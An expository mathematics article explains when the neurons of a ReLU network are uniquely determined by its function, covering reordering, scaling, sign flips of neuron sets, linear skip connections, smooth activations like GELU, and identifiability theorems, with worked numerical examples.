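# Identifiability of ReLU neurons: how sign flips and data symmetries make learned features non-unique

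## ReLU neurons as hyperplanes and what it means to identify one

Neural networks compute their outputs by combining many units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often describe what each of its neurons responds to.

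Identifiability is the question of whether two networks that give the same output for every input must contain the same neurons. For ReLU networks this is mostly true, but there are exceptions, and there are many more exceptions when the two networks only have to agree on the data.

### One neuron, one kink

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

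where x is the input, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias, aᵢ is its outgoing weight (a vector, if the network has several outputs) and c is a constant added at the end, the output bias. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the same formula without c. Nothing much hangs on this, since a neuron with zero incoming weights and a positive bias can supply the constant.

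With a single input number, the graph of f is a line with bends in it. Take three neurons and c = 0:

| Kink at | w | b | a | Active for | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x > −1 | max(0, x + 1) |
| x = 1 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | x > 1 | −1.5 max(0, 2x − 2) |
| x = 3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | x < 3 | max(0, 3 − x) |

Each neuron switches on or off where wx + b = 0. For x < −1, only the neuron with its kink at 3 is active, and f has slope −1. At x = −1, a second neuron switches on and adds a slope of 1, so f is flat at a height of 4. At x = 1, a third neuron switches on and adds a slope of −1.5 × 2 = −3. At x = 3, the first neuron switches off, which removes its slope of −1 and leaves f with slope −2. The values of f at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, −2 and −4.

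From left to right, the slope changes by +1, −3 and +1. Each change is a times the absolute value of w. At 3, a downward slope ends, which bends the graph upward by exactly as much as the start of an equally steep upward slope would.

With more inputs, the switching point becomes a line, a plane or, in general, a hyperplane. This kink hyperplane is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. The neuron's output is above zero on only one side, called the active side, and the vector w points into that side. There, the neuron outputs the distance to the kink hyperplane times the length of w. On the other side it outputs zero. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the kink hyperplane is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which passes through (2, 1) and (6, −2). The vector w has length 5 and the point (5, 5) lies at distance 5 from the line, so the neuron outputs 25 there. It also outputs 25 at (9, 2), which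 is the same distance from the line because the step from (5, 5) to (9, 2) is parallel to it.

Terminology varies across papers. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) also uses "kink hyperplane", Theiss and colleagues use "activation hyperplane", and Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, use "fold-set" for all the places where a network's function bends. In deeper networks, a neuron's boundary is still flat relative to the layer below it, but in the original input space it can bend where it crosses the folds of earlier neurons.

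### The trivial symmetries

Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, never changes what a ReLU network computes. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

Reordering the neurons only changes the order in which their contributions are summed. For scaling, suppose we halve the incoming weight and bias of the neuron with its kink at 1, giving w = 1 and b = −1, and double its outgoing weight to a = −3. At x = 4 the neuron contributed −1.5 × 6 = −9 before the change and contributes −3 × 3 = −9 after it. At x = 0 it contributes zero in both cases. Scaling preserves the contribution for every positive factor α because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). This identity fails for negative factors. For example, with α = −1 and z = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2.

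Neither reordering nor scaling should worry someone who interprets individual neurons. Reordering only changes a neuron's index. Scaling multiplies all of its responses by one number, which changes their raw size but preserves the kink hyperplane, the active side, the ranking of inputs from weakest to strongest response, and the neuron's contribution to the output. Comparing an activation of 12 in one neuron with an activation of 3 in another therefore means little until each is multiplied by its outgoing weight.

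Scaling matters more when researchers compare whole layers. They often do this with the representational similarity matrix, the table of inner products between a layer's responses to each pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues write this matrix as a sum with one term per neuron, and each term contains the products of that neuron's responses to each pair of inputs. Halving a neuron's responses therefore cuts its term to a quarter, even when the network's function stays the same.

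### What "identifiable" means

The definition of identifiability has to allow for changes like these, or no ReLU network would qualify. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, define it in terms of a class of networks and a rule for which networks count as equivalent. The class is identifiable up to that rule if any two of its networks that give the same output for every input are equivalent. For ReLU networks, the usual rule is that two networks are equivalent if they differ only by reordering and positive scaling.

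Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a list of symmetries complete if it can turn any parameter setting into any other that realizes the same function. Their survey includes an example in which rescaling is not complete even for a single ReLU neuron. The neuron max(0, wx + b) gives the zero function for both (w, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one into the other. Cases like this are why most theorems cover only generic parameters, meaning all except a set of measure zero.

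The function a network computes can determine some properties of a neuron and not others, so it helps to ask separately whether the hyperplane, the active side, the size of the response and the set of neurons as a whole are identifiable.

The hyperplane is the easiest part of a neuron to determine from f. In the example, f has kinks at −1, 1 and 3. A ReLU neuron is smooth everywhere except at its kink, so any one-layer ReLU network that computes f must have at least one neuron with its kink at each of those points.

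The active side is harder to identify, because a neuron active on either the left or the right of x = 3 can produce the same upward bend of 1 there. Reversing one neuron alone would change the slope of f, but reversing another can cancel that change. For example, replacing max(0, x + 1) with max(0, −x − 1) and max(0, 3 − x) with max(0, x − 3), while raising c from 0 to 4, leaves f unchanged everywhere, including at the seven values listed above. The changes cancel because the slopes of the two neurons, 1 and −1, add up to zero.

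If a single neuron produces the bend of −3 at x = 1, then the function determines the product a|w| = −3, but not the separate magnitudes of the outgoing weight a and the incoming weight w.

Identification can also concern the whole set of neurons, including how many there are. Two copies of max(0, x + 1) with outgoing weights 0.4 and 0.6 compute the same function as one copy with outgoing weight 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei call such copies clones, and any uniqueness theorem up to reordering has to exclude them, whatever the nonlinearity. A network can also contain neurons that cancel. For example, 7 max(0, x − 5) and −7 max(0, x − 5) together add nothing to f at any input. Someone inspecting either neuron would find a clear response to inputs above 5, even though the network's output has no bend at 5.

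### Agreement everywhere and agreement on the data

So far, "the same function" has meant the same output for every possible input. Training compares outputs with targets only on the inputs in the data, and two networks can match on all of those inputs but differ elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of symmetry: those that preserve the output on all inputs, those that preserve it on a particular batch of data, and a still weaker kind that preserves only the average over a distribution.

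If the inputs in the data all lie between −1 and 1, the data determine none of the hyperplanes. The three-neuron network outputs 4 on every such input, and so does a network with no neurons and c = 4.

In a milder case with two inputs, the data all lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Neurons with bias −2 and incoming weights (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) then respond identically to every data point, although the first depends only on x₁, the second only on x₂ and the third on their sum. Their kink hyperplanes are three different lines that cross the diagonal at the same point. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Under its assumptions, when inputs are confined to a linear subspace, the responses determine only the part of a neuron's adjustable weights that acts within that subspace.

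Data can still help identify a network. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a sufficient condition under which two networks that agree on a suitable subset of inputs must have the same weights, up to the trivial symmetries, and hence agree everywhere. The condition depends on both the network and the subset, and one has to check that it holds.

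### Why this matters for reading neurons

Calling a neuron a detector of something is a claim about which inputs activate it. In the example, the neuron with its kink at −1 looks like a detector of inputs above −1, while in the rewritten network the neuron with the same kink looks like a detector of inputs below −1. Each description is accurate for its own network, but neither is a fact about f, so an explanation of why f behaves as it does shouldn't rely on either.

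Bona-Pellissier and colleagues motivate their theorem partly by arguing that interpreting what happens at each layer means more if the function determines the weights uniquely, apart from elementary changes. Theiss and colleagues raise a similar worry about comparing brains with networks, because such comparisons rely on the assumption that the geometry of a layer's responses reflects the computation. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on) and got six distinct solutions from different random starting points.

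The question has become more pressing because researchers are studying single neurons again. For some years, interpretability researchers mostly worked with features extracted by a second trained model, because they thought a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this and reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in image models with some ordinary architectural improvements, compared with almost none in the older InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in language models directly as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

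These are good reasons to think that many neurons have roles we can describe. They don't establish whether another network with the same behavior would have the same neurons, because a neuron can be interpretable and still be one of several equivalent options. The units studied can also differ. For instance, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two signals, so theorems about ReLU kinks don't directly apply to them.

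### From tanh to ReLU

Uniqueness theorems came first for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Robert Hecht-Nielsen posed the problem in 1990. Sussmann solved it for one hidden layer in 1992, proving that if no smaller network computes the same function, the weights are unique up to exchanging neurons and negating them (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*). Negating a neuron means reversing the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, which leaves the network's function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A minimal network with three hidden neurons therefore has exactly 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent versions.

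Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, presented at a 1993 conference, extended uniqueness to any number of layers. Their proof gives the network complex inputs, for which tanh has evenly spaced poles, points where it goes to infinity. For a neuron in the first layer, the spacing and position of these poles determine the weight and bias up to sign. Infinitely many poles from the next layer accumulate at each pole of one layer, so the nesting reveals the network's depth. The theorem requires generic weights, under conditions including that every weight and bias is nonzero. Vlačić and Bölcskei object that hardly anyone in practical machine learning would now call such a network generic.

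That proof has no direct counterpart for ReLU, which has a corner and doesn't extend to complex inputs in this way. ReLU theorems use the corners instead, and they came much later. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert, who knew of no earlier theoretical result of this kind for ReLU, proved one for networks whose layers don't widen with depth. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) have since shown that identifiable parameters exist in every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. For one hidden layer, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies all the symmetries. Beyond the immediate ones, there is exactly one further class, which comes from the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

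## Sign flips: when a neuron can be swapped for its mirror image

Ramakrishnan's one further class of symmetries rests on the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. For positive z, the first term is z and the second is zero. For negative z, the first term is zero and the second is −z, so subtracting it gives z.

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and bias b outputs ReLU(w·x + b). Its mirror image has incoming weights −w and bias −b, so it bends at the same hyperplane but is active on the opposite side. The two outputs differ by w·x + b, which has no bends. A sign flip, which replaces a neuron with its mirror image, therefore preserves the position and size of every bend in the network's function but tilts the whole function.

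### Why the outgoing weight can't undo a flip

In a tanh network, negating the outgoing weight as well undoes the flip. This doesn't work for ReLU, as we can see by rewriting the identity as max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2. For example, the two terms are 3 and 3 at z = 6, and 3 and −3 at z = −6. A flip leaves the first term unchanged but negates the second, so preserving the first term requires keeping the outgoing weight the same, while preserving the second requires negating it. No outgoing weight does both, so the correction has to come from elsewhere in the network.

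Theiss and colleagues apply this split to every neuron in a layer. With an output bias c, the result is

f(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·x + bᵢ| + ½ (Σ aᵢwᵢ)·x + ½ Σ aᵢbᵢ + c

The first sum contains all the kinks and doesn't depend on the neurons' orientations. The rest is the affine remainder, a linear function plus a constant. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations of orientations, and the functions they produce differ only in this remainder.

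*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) avoids the problem by replacing ReLU with |z|. It studies a "student" network trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. A ReLU student can do this perfectly and still contain a neuron whose direction matches no teacher neuron. If the networks use |z| instead, every neuron in a perfect student has the same direction as a teacher neuron or the opposite one.

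They also point out that subtracting the best linear fit from a ReLU teacher's output turns it into an absolute-value teacher, as long as the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Their networks have no biases, so each |wᵢ·x| takes the same value at x and −x and is uncorrelated with any linear function. The best linear fit is then exactly ½(Σ aᵢwᵢ)·x. Subtracting it leaves ½Σ aᵢ|wᵢ·x|, which doesn't depend on which side each neuron was active on.

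### The rule for flipping several neurons

Take a set F of neurons in the same layer and flip all of them, keeping their outgoing weights. Each neuron's contribution to the output falls by aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), so the output falls by

(Σ aᵢwᵢ)·x + Σ aᵢbᵢ

with both sums taken over F. If Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0, the part that depends on x disappears, and raising the output bias c by Σ aᵢbᵢ restores the original function at every input. If Σ aᵢwᵢ isn't zero, no change to c can do this, because the error varies with x.

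A set of neurons is flippable if Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0. In the earlier three-neuron example, the two flipped neurons had products aw of 1 and −1, which sum to zero. Their products ab were 1 and 3, which sum to 4, so c had to rise from 0 to 4.

*Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) states the same condition slightly differently: the weighted sum of the neurons' inputs to the ReLU, Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), must be constant. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to every activation function that is the sum of an even function and a linear one.

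With a single output, a set of neurons is flippable if the vectors aᵢwᵢ, drawn as arrows head to tail, return to the starting point. A single neuron with nonzero weights is never flippable. Two neurons are flippable only if their arrows are equal and opposite, which makes their kink hyperplanes parallel. Three are flippable only if their arrows form a triangle, possibly one flattened into a line.

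A layer with linearly independent incoming weight vectors therefore has no flippable sets. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff (2018), in *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time*, assume this independence when they recover the exact weights of a bias-free ReLU network, up to reordering and positive scaling, from its outputs on Gaussian inputs. They note that an earlier method for smooth activation functions recovered each neuron's incoming weights only up to sign, but that recovering a ReLU network also requires the sign.

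The condition for a flip is stricter when the network has more than one output. Each aᵢ is then a vector, and Σ aᵢwᵢᵀ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of an output and an input. Every entry must be zero, so a set that is flippable for one output can fail for another. For example, the set is no longer flippable if a second output depends on only one of the neurons in it.

### A triangular bump

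The function max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. Each of its three neurons is active to the right of its breakpoint. Theiss and colleagues use this example to show that even the smallest network that computes a function need not be unique up to reordering and scaling of its neurons.

The products aw are 1, −2 and 1, which sum to zero. The products ab are 1, 0 and −1, which also sum to zero, so the output bias doesn't change. The mirror version is max(0, −x − 1) − 2 max(0, −x) + max(0, 1 − x). Each triple in the table gives the responses of the neurons with kinks at −1, 0 and 1, before multiplication by the outgoing weights 1, −2 and 1.

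| x | Original responses | Original output | Mirror responses | Mirror output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At x = 2, the original neurons are all active and cancel each other, while the mirror neurons all output zero. The peak at x = 0 comes from the neuron with its kink at −1 in the original network and from the neuron with its kink at 1 in the mirror version, even though both networks compute the same function with the minimum of three neurons.

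No smaller group among the three is flippable, since 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 1 = 2. With exactly three neurons, the bump therefore has two versions, one facing right and one facing left. A fourth neuron allows more. Split the middle neuron into two copies with outgoing weight −1 each. One copy and the neuron with its kink at 1 now have products aw of −1 and 1, so they form a flippable set. Flipping them gives

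max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1

in which the two outer neurons face each other. At x = 0.5 this is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, as before. Flipping the other outer neuron instead makes them face away from each other. With five neurons, the split between copies can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many versions even after we discount reordering and scaling. Martinelli and colleagues call a group that mixes both orientations of a neuron in this way a "linear duplicate" group.

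### Three neurons in the plane

The second example has two inputs and three neurons, with incoming weights of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each neuron has a = 1 and b = −1. The three kink lines enclose an equilateral triangle around the origin, and each neuron is active beyond one side of the triangle.

The weight vectors sum to zero, so the three neurons form a flippable set. The products ab sum to −3, so the output bias has to fall by 3:

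Σ max(0, wᵢ·x − 1) = Σ max(0, 1 − wᵢ·x) − 3

| Input | Original responses | Output | Mirror responses | Output after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 2 |
| (−4, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 0.73, 0 | 0.73 | 1, 0, 2.73 | 0.73 |

Inside the triangle, all the original neurons are inactive and all the mirror neurons are active. If most of the data lie there, the original network looks sparse because its neurons fire only on unusual inputs, while the mirror version looks dense because its neurons fire on nearly every input. How often a neuron fires is therefore another property that the function doesn't determine.

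Ramakrishnan works through a similar network, with incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and biases −2, −1 and −1. All outgoing weights are 1, and the flip lowers the output bias from −6 to −10. The network is a counterexample to a lemma in earlier work, which says that under certain conditions only reordering and positive scaling preserve the function. It meets all of those conditions, which mostly concern how the bent hyperplanes cross one another. Its neurons can still be flipped because Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0, so well-behaved crossings evidently aren't enough to rule out a flip.

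Petzka and colleagues give a more extreme case. With inputs x and y, the six-neuron network

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + max(0, y) − max(0, −y) − max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y)

outputs zero everywhere, because the three pairs add up to x + y − (x + y). Each neuron has its own active side, distinct from those of the other five, and responds to half of the plane. Moving the three negative terms to the other side of the equation turns this into a statement about flips: the neurons max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, −x − y) have the same sum as their mirror images.

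### Rare among random weights, forced by some targets

For any given set of neurons, Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0 is an exact equation, so random weights satisfy it with probability zero. A layer has only finitely many sets of neurons, so a random layer almost surely has no flippable set. This is why Petzka and colleagues describe these cases as degenerate, and why theorems about generic parameters can ignore them.

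The number of sets of neurons whose products aw nearly sum to zero depends on how many neurons there are per input. A layer with one input and 20 neurons has more than a million sets. If the products are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum closest to zero is typically within about a hundred-thousandth of it. With 100 inputs and 20 neurons, the random weight vectors point in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding more of them makes the sum longer, and no set has a sum close to zero.

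Trained weights aren't random, though, and some target functions force the sum to be exactly zero. Suppose a one-input network computes a bump that is flat on both sides. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons (those with positive w) are active, so the slope there is the sum of aw over those neurons. Since the function is flat there, the sum is zero, which is all these neurons need to form a flippable set. The same argument on the far left shows that the left-facing neurons form one too. This holds for every one-layer ReLU network that computes such a function, regardless of its width or how it was trained.

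A similar argument works with several inputs. Far out in a direction u, the function grows at the rate Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·u), and in the opposite direction at the rate Σ aᵢ max(0, −wᵢ·u). By the sign identity, these rates differ by (Σ aᵢwᵢ)·u. The layer's neurons can therefore all be flipped together exactly when the function grows equally fast in every pair of opposite directions. The three-direction network meets this condition because one neuron eventually grows at rate 1 moving right from the origin, and two neurons grow at rate ½ each moving left. Functions that take the same value at x and −x also meet it, as do functions that level off in all directions.

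One weakness of this argument is that it depends on how the network behaves far from the origin. Data can make a network flat only over the range they cover, so a network that fits a bump between −2 and 2 might slope upward beyond 2. Neurons with kinks outside that range can also contribute to the slope inside it. Exact cancellation is therefore guaranteed only for networks that compute the bump everywhere, and I expect it to hold only approximately in trained networks.

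### When the sum is small but not zero

Let s = Σ aᵢwᵢ over the flipped neurons. Flipping them and making the usual change to the output bias subtracts s·x from the original function. The error at an input x is therefore at most the length of s times the length of x.

For example, changing the middle outgoing weight of the bump from −2 to −1.9 gives s = 1 − 1.9 + 1 = 0.1. At x = 2, the three-neuron network outputs 3 − 3.8 + 1 = 0.2 and its mirror version outputs 0. At x = −2, the original outputs 0 and the mirror version outputs 1 − 3.8 + 3 = 0.2. At x = 0, both output 1. The mirror output minus the original is −0.2, 0.2 and 0, which matches −0.1x. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.12, compared with a bump of height 1.

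If the inputs have a nonzero mean μ, changing the output bias again centers the error, making it −s·(x − μ). Its mean square is sᵀCs, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the root-mean-square error is the length of s. The error can be much smaller than this if the data barely vary in the direction of s, and it is zero if they don't vary in that direction at all.

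So an approximate flip causes little error when s is short, and the remaining error is a linear function, which other neurons may be able to correct. Petzka and colleagues briefly suggest that exact flips are unlikely to matter much in practice, but that near-degenerate cases could still have an effect. I think this is right, and the near-degenerate cases probably matter more than exact flips in trained networks with few inputs.

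### Linear skip connections

The correction that a flip needs is always linear, so a network with a trainable linear path from input to output can supply it directly. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + Vx + c

where V is a trainable matrix, often called a linear skip connection because it bypasses the neurons. To flip neuron i on its own, add aᵢwᵢᵀ to V and aᵢbᵢ to c. For instance, max(0, 2x − 2) becomes max(0, 2 − 2x) + 2x − 2. Both versions give 4 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0.

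Because no sum has to vanish here, each neuron can be flipped independently of the others, so a layer with 10 neurons can compute the same function with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices of orientation. Even for generic weights, a neuron's orientation in such a network therefore carries no information about the function.

Neurons can also form the skip connection, since max(0, v·x) − max(0, −v·x) = v·x. If there is one output, two spare neurons are enough to correct any number of flips. Petzka and colleagues therefore reduce a network to ReLU neurons with distinct hyperplanes plus a single linear neuron, and define a flip as an operation on one ReLU neuron and the linear neuron together.

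With several outputs, each flipped neuron requires a rank-one correction matrix aᵢwᵢᵀ. Several flips together can require a matrix of higher rank, and therefore more spare pairs. When Martinelli and colleagues reconstruct a network's weights, they choose each neuron's sign by convention, making one particular incoming weight positive. They then use linear regression to find the affine map that makes the needed correction to the output.

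Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, also have skip connections. In a standard transformer, each layer of neurons adds its output to its input x, so the layer computes x + Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c, where σ is the activation function. But the matrix on this skip path is fixed as the identity, and flipping neuron i would require changing it to I + aᵢwᵢᵀ.

Normalization is a second obstacle. Most transformers rescale the vector before it reaches the neurons, so the correction would have to be linear in the rescaled vector, but the skip path carries the original one. Later layers generally can't make the correction either, because they receive only the sum and can't recover the neuron's input from it.

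A fixed residual connection therefore doesn't make single neurons flippable. A set of neurons with Σ aᵢwᵢᵀ = 0 could still be flipped together, but this condition is hard to meet in a large model. If the layer's input and output are vectors of 768 numbers, the condition amounts to 768² = 589,824 equations, and random weights for a typical 3,072 neurons wouldn't come close to satisfying them. It is less clear whether the structure of trained weights changes this. Martinelli and colleagues list residual layers as still needing a symmetry analysis.

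### Linear paths inside deeper networks

In a network with more than one hidden layer, a ReLU neuron that never switches off behaves like a linear one. This can easily happen after the first hidden layer, where all inputs are zero or positive, so a neuron with only positive incoming weights and no negative bias is always active. Petzka and colleagues show that two such neurons can exchange weight in ways that are impossible in a one-layer network, and that this remains possible after small changes to the weights. They doubt that it arises often in this simple form, because about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative in a small network they trained on handwritten digits.

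A first-layer neuron can also act as a linear one without being active everywhere. It only has to be active whenever the next neuron is. Take

g(x) = max(0, max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁) − 1)

When x₂ is negative, the outer neuron is silent, so the kink of max(0, x₂) never shows in the output. We can then replace max(0, x₂) by x₂ without changing g. Substituting max(0, x₁) = x₁ + max(0, −x₁) and regrouping gives

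g(x) = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, −x₁) − 1)

Both versions give 1 at (1, 3), 2 at (−1, 3) and 0 at (2, 1). Only the neuron that read x₁ is flipped, and a change in the other first-layer neuron's weights, from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), corrects for the flip. This change moves the other neuron's kink line from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = x₁, so in this case the function doesn't even determine that neuron's hyperplane.

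*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a general form of this exchange. It reverses the orientation of a set of first-layer neurons and subtracts the sum of their incoming weights from those of one further neuron, whose kink doesn't appear in the output. The exchange in the example above remains possible after small changes to the weights, so it isn't confined to a measure-zero set of weights, as flips in one-layer networks are.

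### GELU, SiLU and softplus

Many language models use smooth relatives of ReLU, and most of these obey the same identity. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU is z times the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each has the form z·g(z) with g(z) + g(−z) = 1, so

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z·g(z) + z·g(−z) = z

Softplus is log(1 + eᶻ), and for it the difference is log((1 + eᶻ)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)) = log(eᶻ) = z.

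| Activation | σ(1) | σ(−1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | 0.841 | −0.159 | 1 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | −0.269 | 1 |
| Softplus | 1.313 | 0.313 | 1 |

The derivation of the flip rule used only this identity, so the same sets are flippable, with the same change to the output bias. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the triangular bump gives a smooth bump that again equals its mirror version. A popular approximation to GELU, which uses tanh in place of Φ, also has the form z·g(z) with g(z) + g(−z) = 1, so it flips in the same way. But these smooth functions lack ReLU's scaling symmetry, because σ(2z) isn't 2σ(z).

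Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope μ instead of setting them to zero, satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + μ)z. The condition on the weights stays the same, and the output bias changes by (1 + μ) Σ aᵢbᵢ.

Other activation functions behave differently, and Theiss and colleagues classify all the standard ones in JAX, a numerical computing library. The logistic sigmoid is like tanh. Since σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), a single neuron can flip if its outgoing weight changes sign and the output bias absorbs the constant. ELU, SELU, Mish and ReLU6 have neither kind of symmetry, so they don't allow these sign exchanges.

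A SwiGLU neuron, the kind in many recent language models, computes a · SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), with two sets of incoming weights, g and u. Negating both u and a leaves the output unchanged, as negating the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh neuron does. Negating the gate weights g subtracts a(g·x)(u·x) from the output. This term is quadratic in x, so a linear skip connection can't cancel it.

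## What a network's function fixes about its neurons

A sign flip changes which inputs a neuron responds to but can leave the network's function unchanged. To see what the function determines about the neurons, suppose we can evaluate a network with one hidden layer at any input but can't see its weights.

### Kinks, jumps and the affine remainder

In each region bounded by the kink hyperplanes, f is linear and its gradient is constant. We can therefore find the kinks by comparing gradients at enough inputs.

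We can also measure the jump in the gradient, which is aᵢwᵢ when an input crosses to the active side of neuron i. Flips preserve every bend, so crossing in the same direction after a flip gives the same jump. Rescaling also preserves the jump's size, which is aᵢ times the length of wᵢ. If several neurons share a hyperplane, f determines only the sum of their jumps.

Once we know the hyperplanes and the jumps, we can subtract half of each jump's size times the distance to its hyperplane. What is left is the affine remainder. For the three-neuron example with kinks at −1, 1 and 3, the split is

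f(x) = ½|x + 1| − 1.5|x − 1| + ½|x − 3| − 1.5x + 3.5

At x = 0 this gives 0.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 4, as before. The remainder's slope, −1.5, is the average of f's slopes at the far left and far right, −1 and −2.

Theiss and colleagues prove that two one-layer ReLU networks, possibly of different widths, are equivalent exactly when they have the same total jump at every hyperplane and the same affine remainder. A hyperplane that appears in only one network counts as having a jump of zero in the other. Equivalent networks can be converted into each other by a chain of function-preserving changes from the paper's catalog (reordering, rescaling, flips, and adding or removing redundant neurons).

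Orientation affects only the remainder, where a flip reverses the sign of a neuron's contribution, ½aᵢwᵢ·x. In the example, each outer neuron contributes +½ to the remainder's slope if it faces right and −½ if it faces left, while the middle neuron contributes −1.5 if it faces right and +1.5 if it faces left. Only two of the eight combinations of orientations add up to −1.5. In both, the middle neuron faces right and the outer two face opposite ways. So f determines the middle neuron's orientation, but not which of the outer neurons faces right.

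This makes a neuron's orientation harder to recover than its position. We can find a kink and its jump by looking at f close to the hyperplane, but we can't tell from there which side the neuron is active on. We need the slope of the remainder and the jumps of all the other neurons to determine that.

### When the neurons are unique

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give an exact condition for one hidden layer. They call two neurons in a layer twins if they have the same kink hyperplane, whether they face the same way or opposite ways. Their theorem states that f determines the weights from its values on some bounded set of inputs, up to the trivial symmetries, exactly when

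- the layer has no twins, and
- no non-empty set of neurons has Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0 (or Σ aᵢwᵢᵀ = 0 if there are several outputs).

The second condition says that the layer has no flippable set.

The core of the proof compares a network that meets both conditions with another network that computes the same function and has no twins and no neurons with all-zero incoming or outgoing weights. Each neuron in the first network has a hyperplane that the finitely many other hyperplanes of the two networks can't cover, so some point on it lies on none of the others. At that point f has a kink, and only a neuron with the same hyperplane can produce it. The second network must therefore contain such a neuron, and only one, because it has no twins. The same argument works in the other direction, so the neurons pair off and the two networks have the same width.

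The jumps within each pair are equal, so after rescaling, the two neurons are either identical or mirror images. Subtracting one network from the other cancels the identical pairs and leaves aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) for each mirrored pair. Since the difference between the networks is zero everywhere, Σ aᵢwᵢ over the mirrored pairs must be zero. Under the second condition, this is possible only if there are no mirrored pairs.

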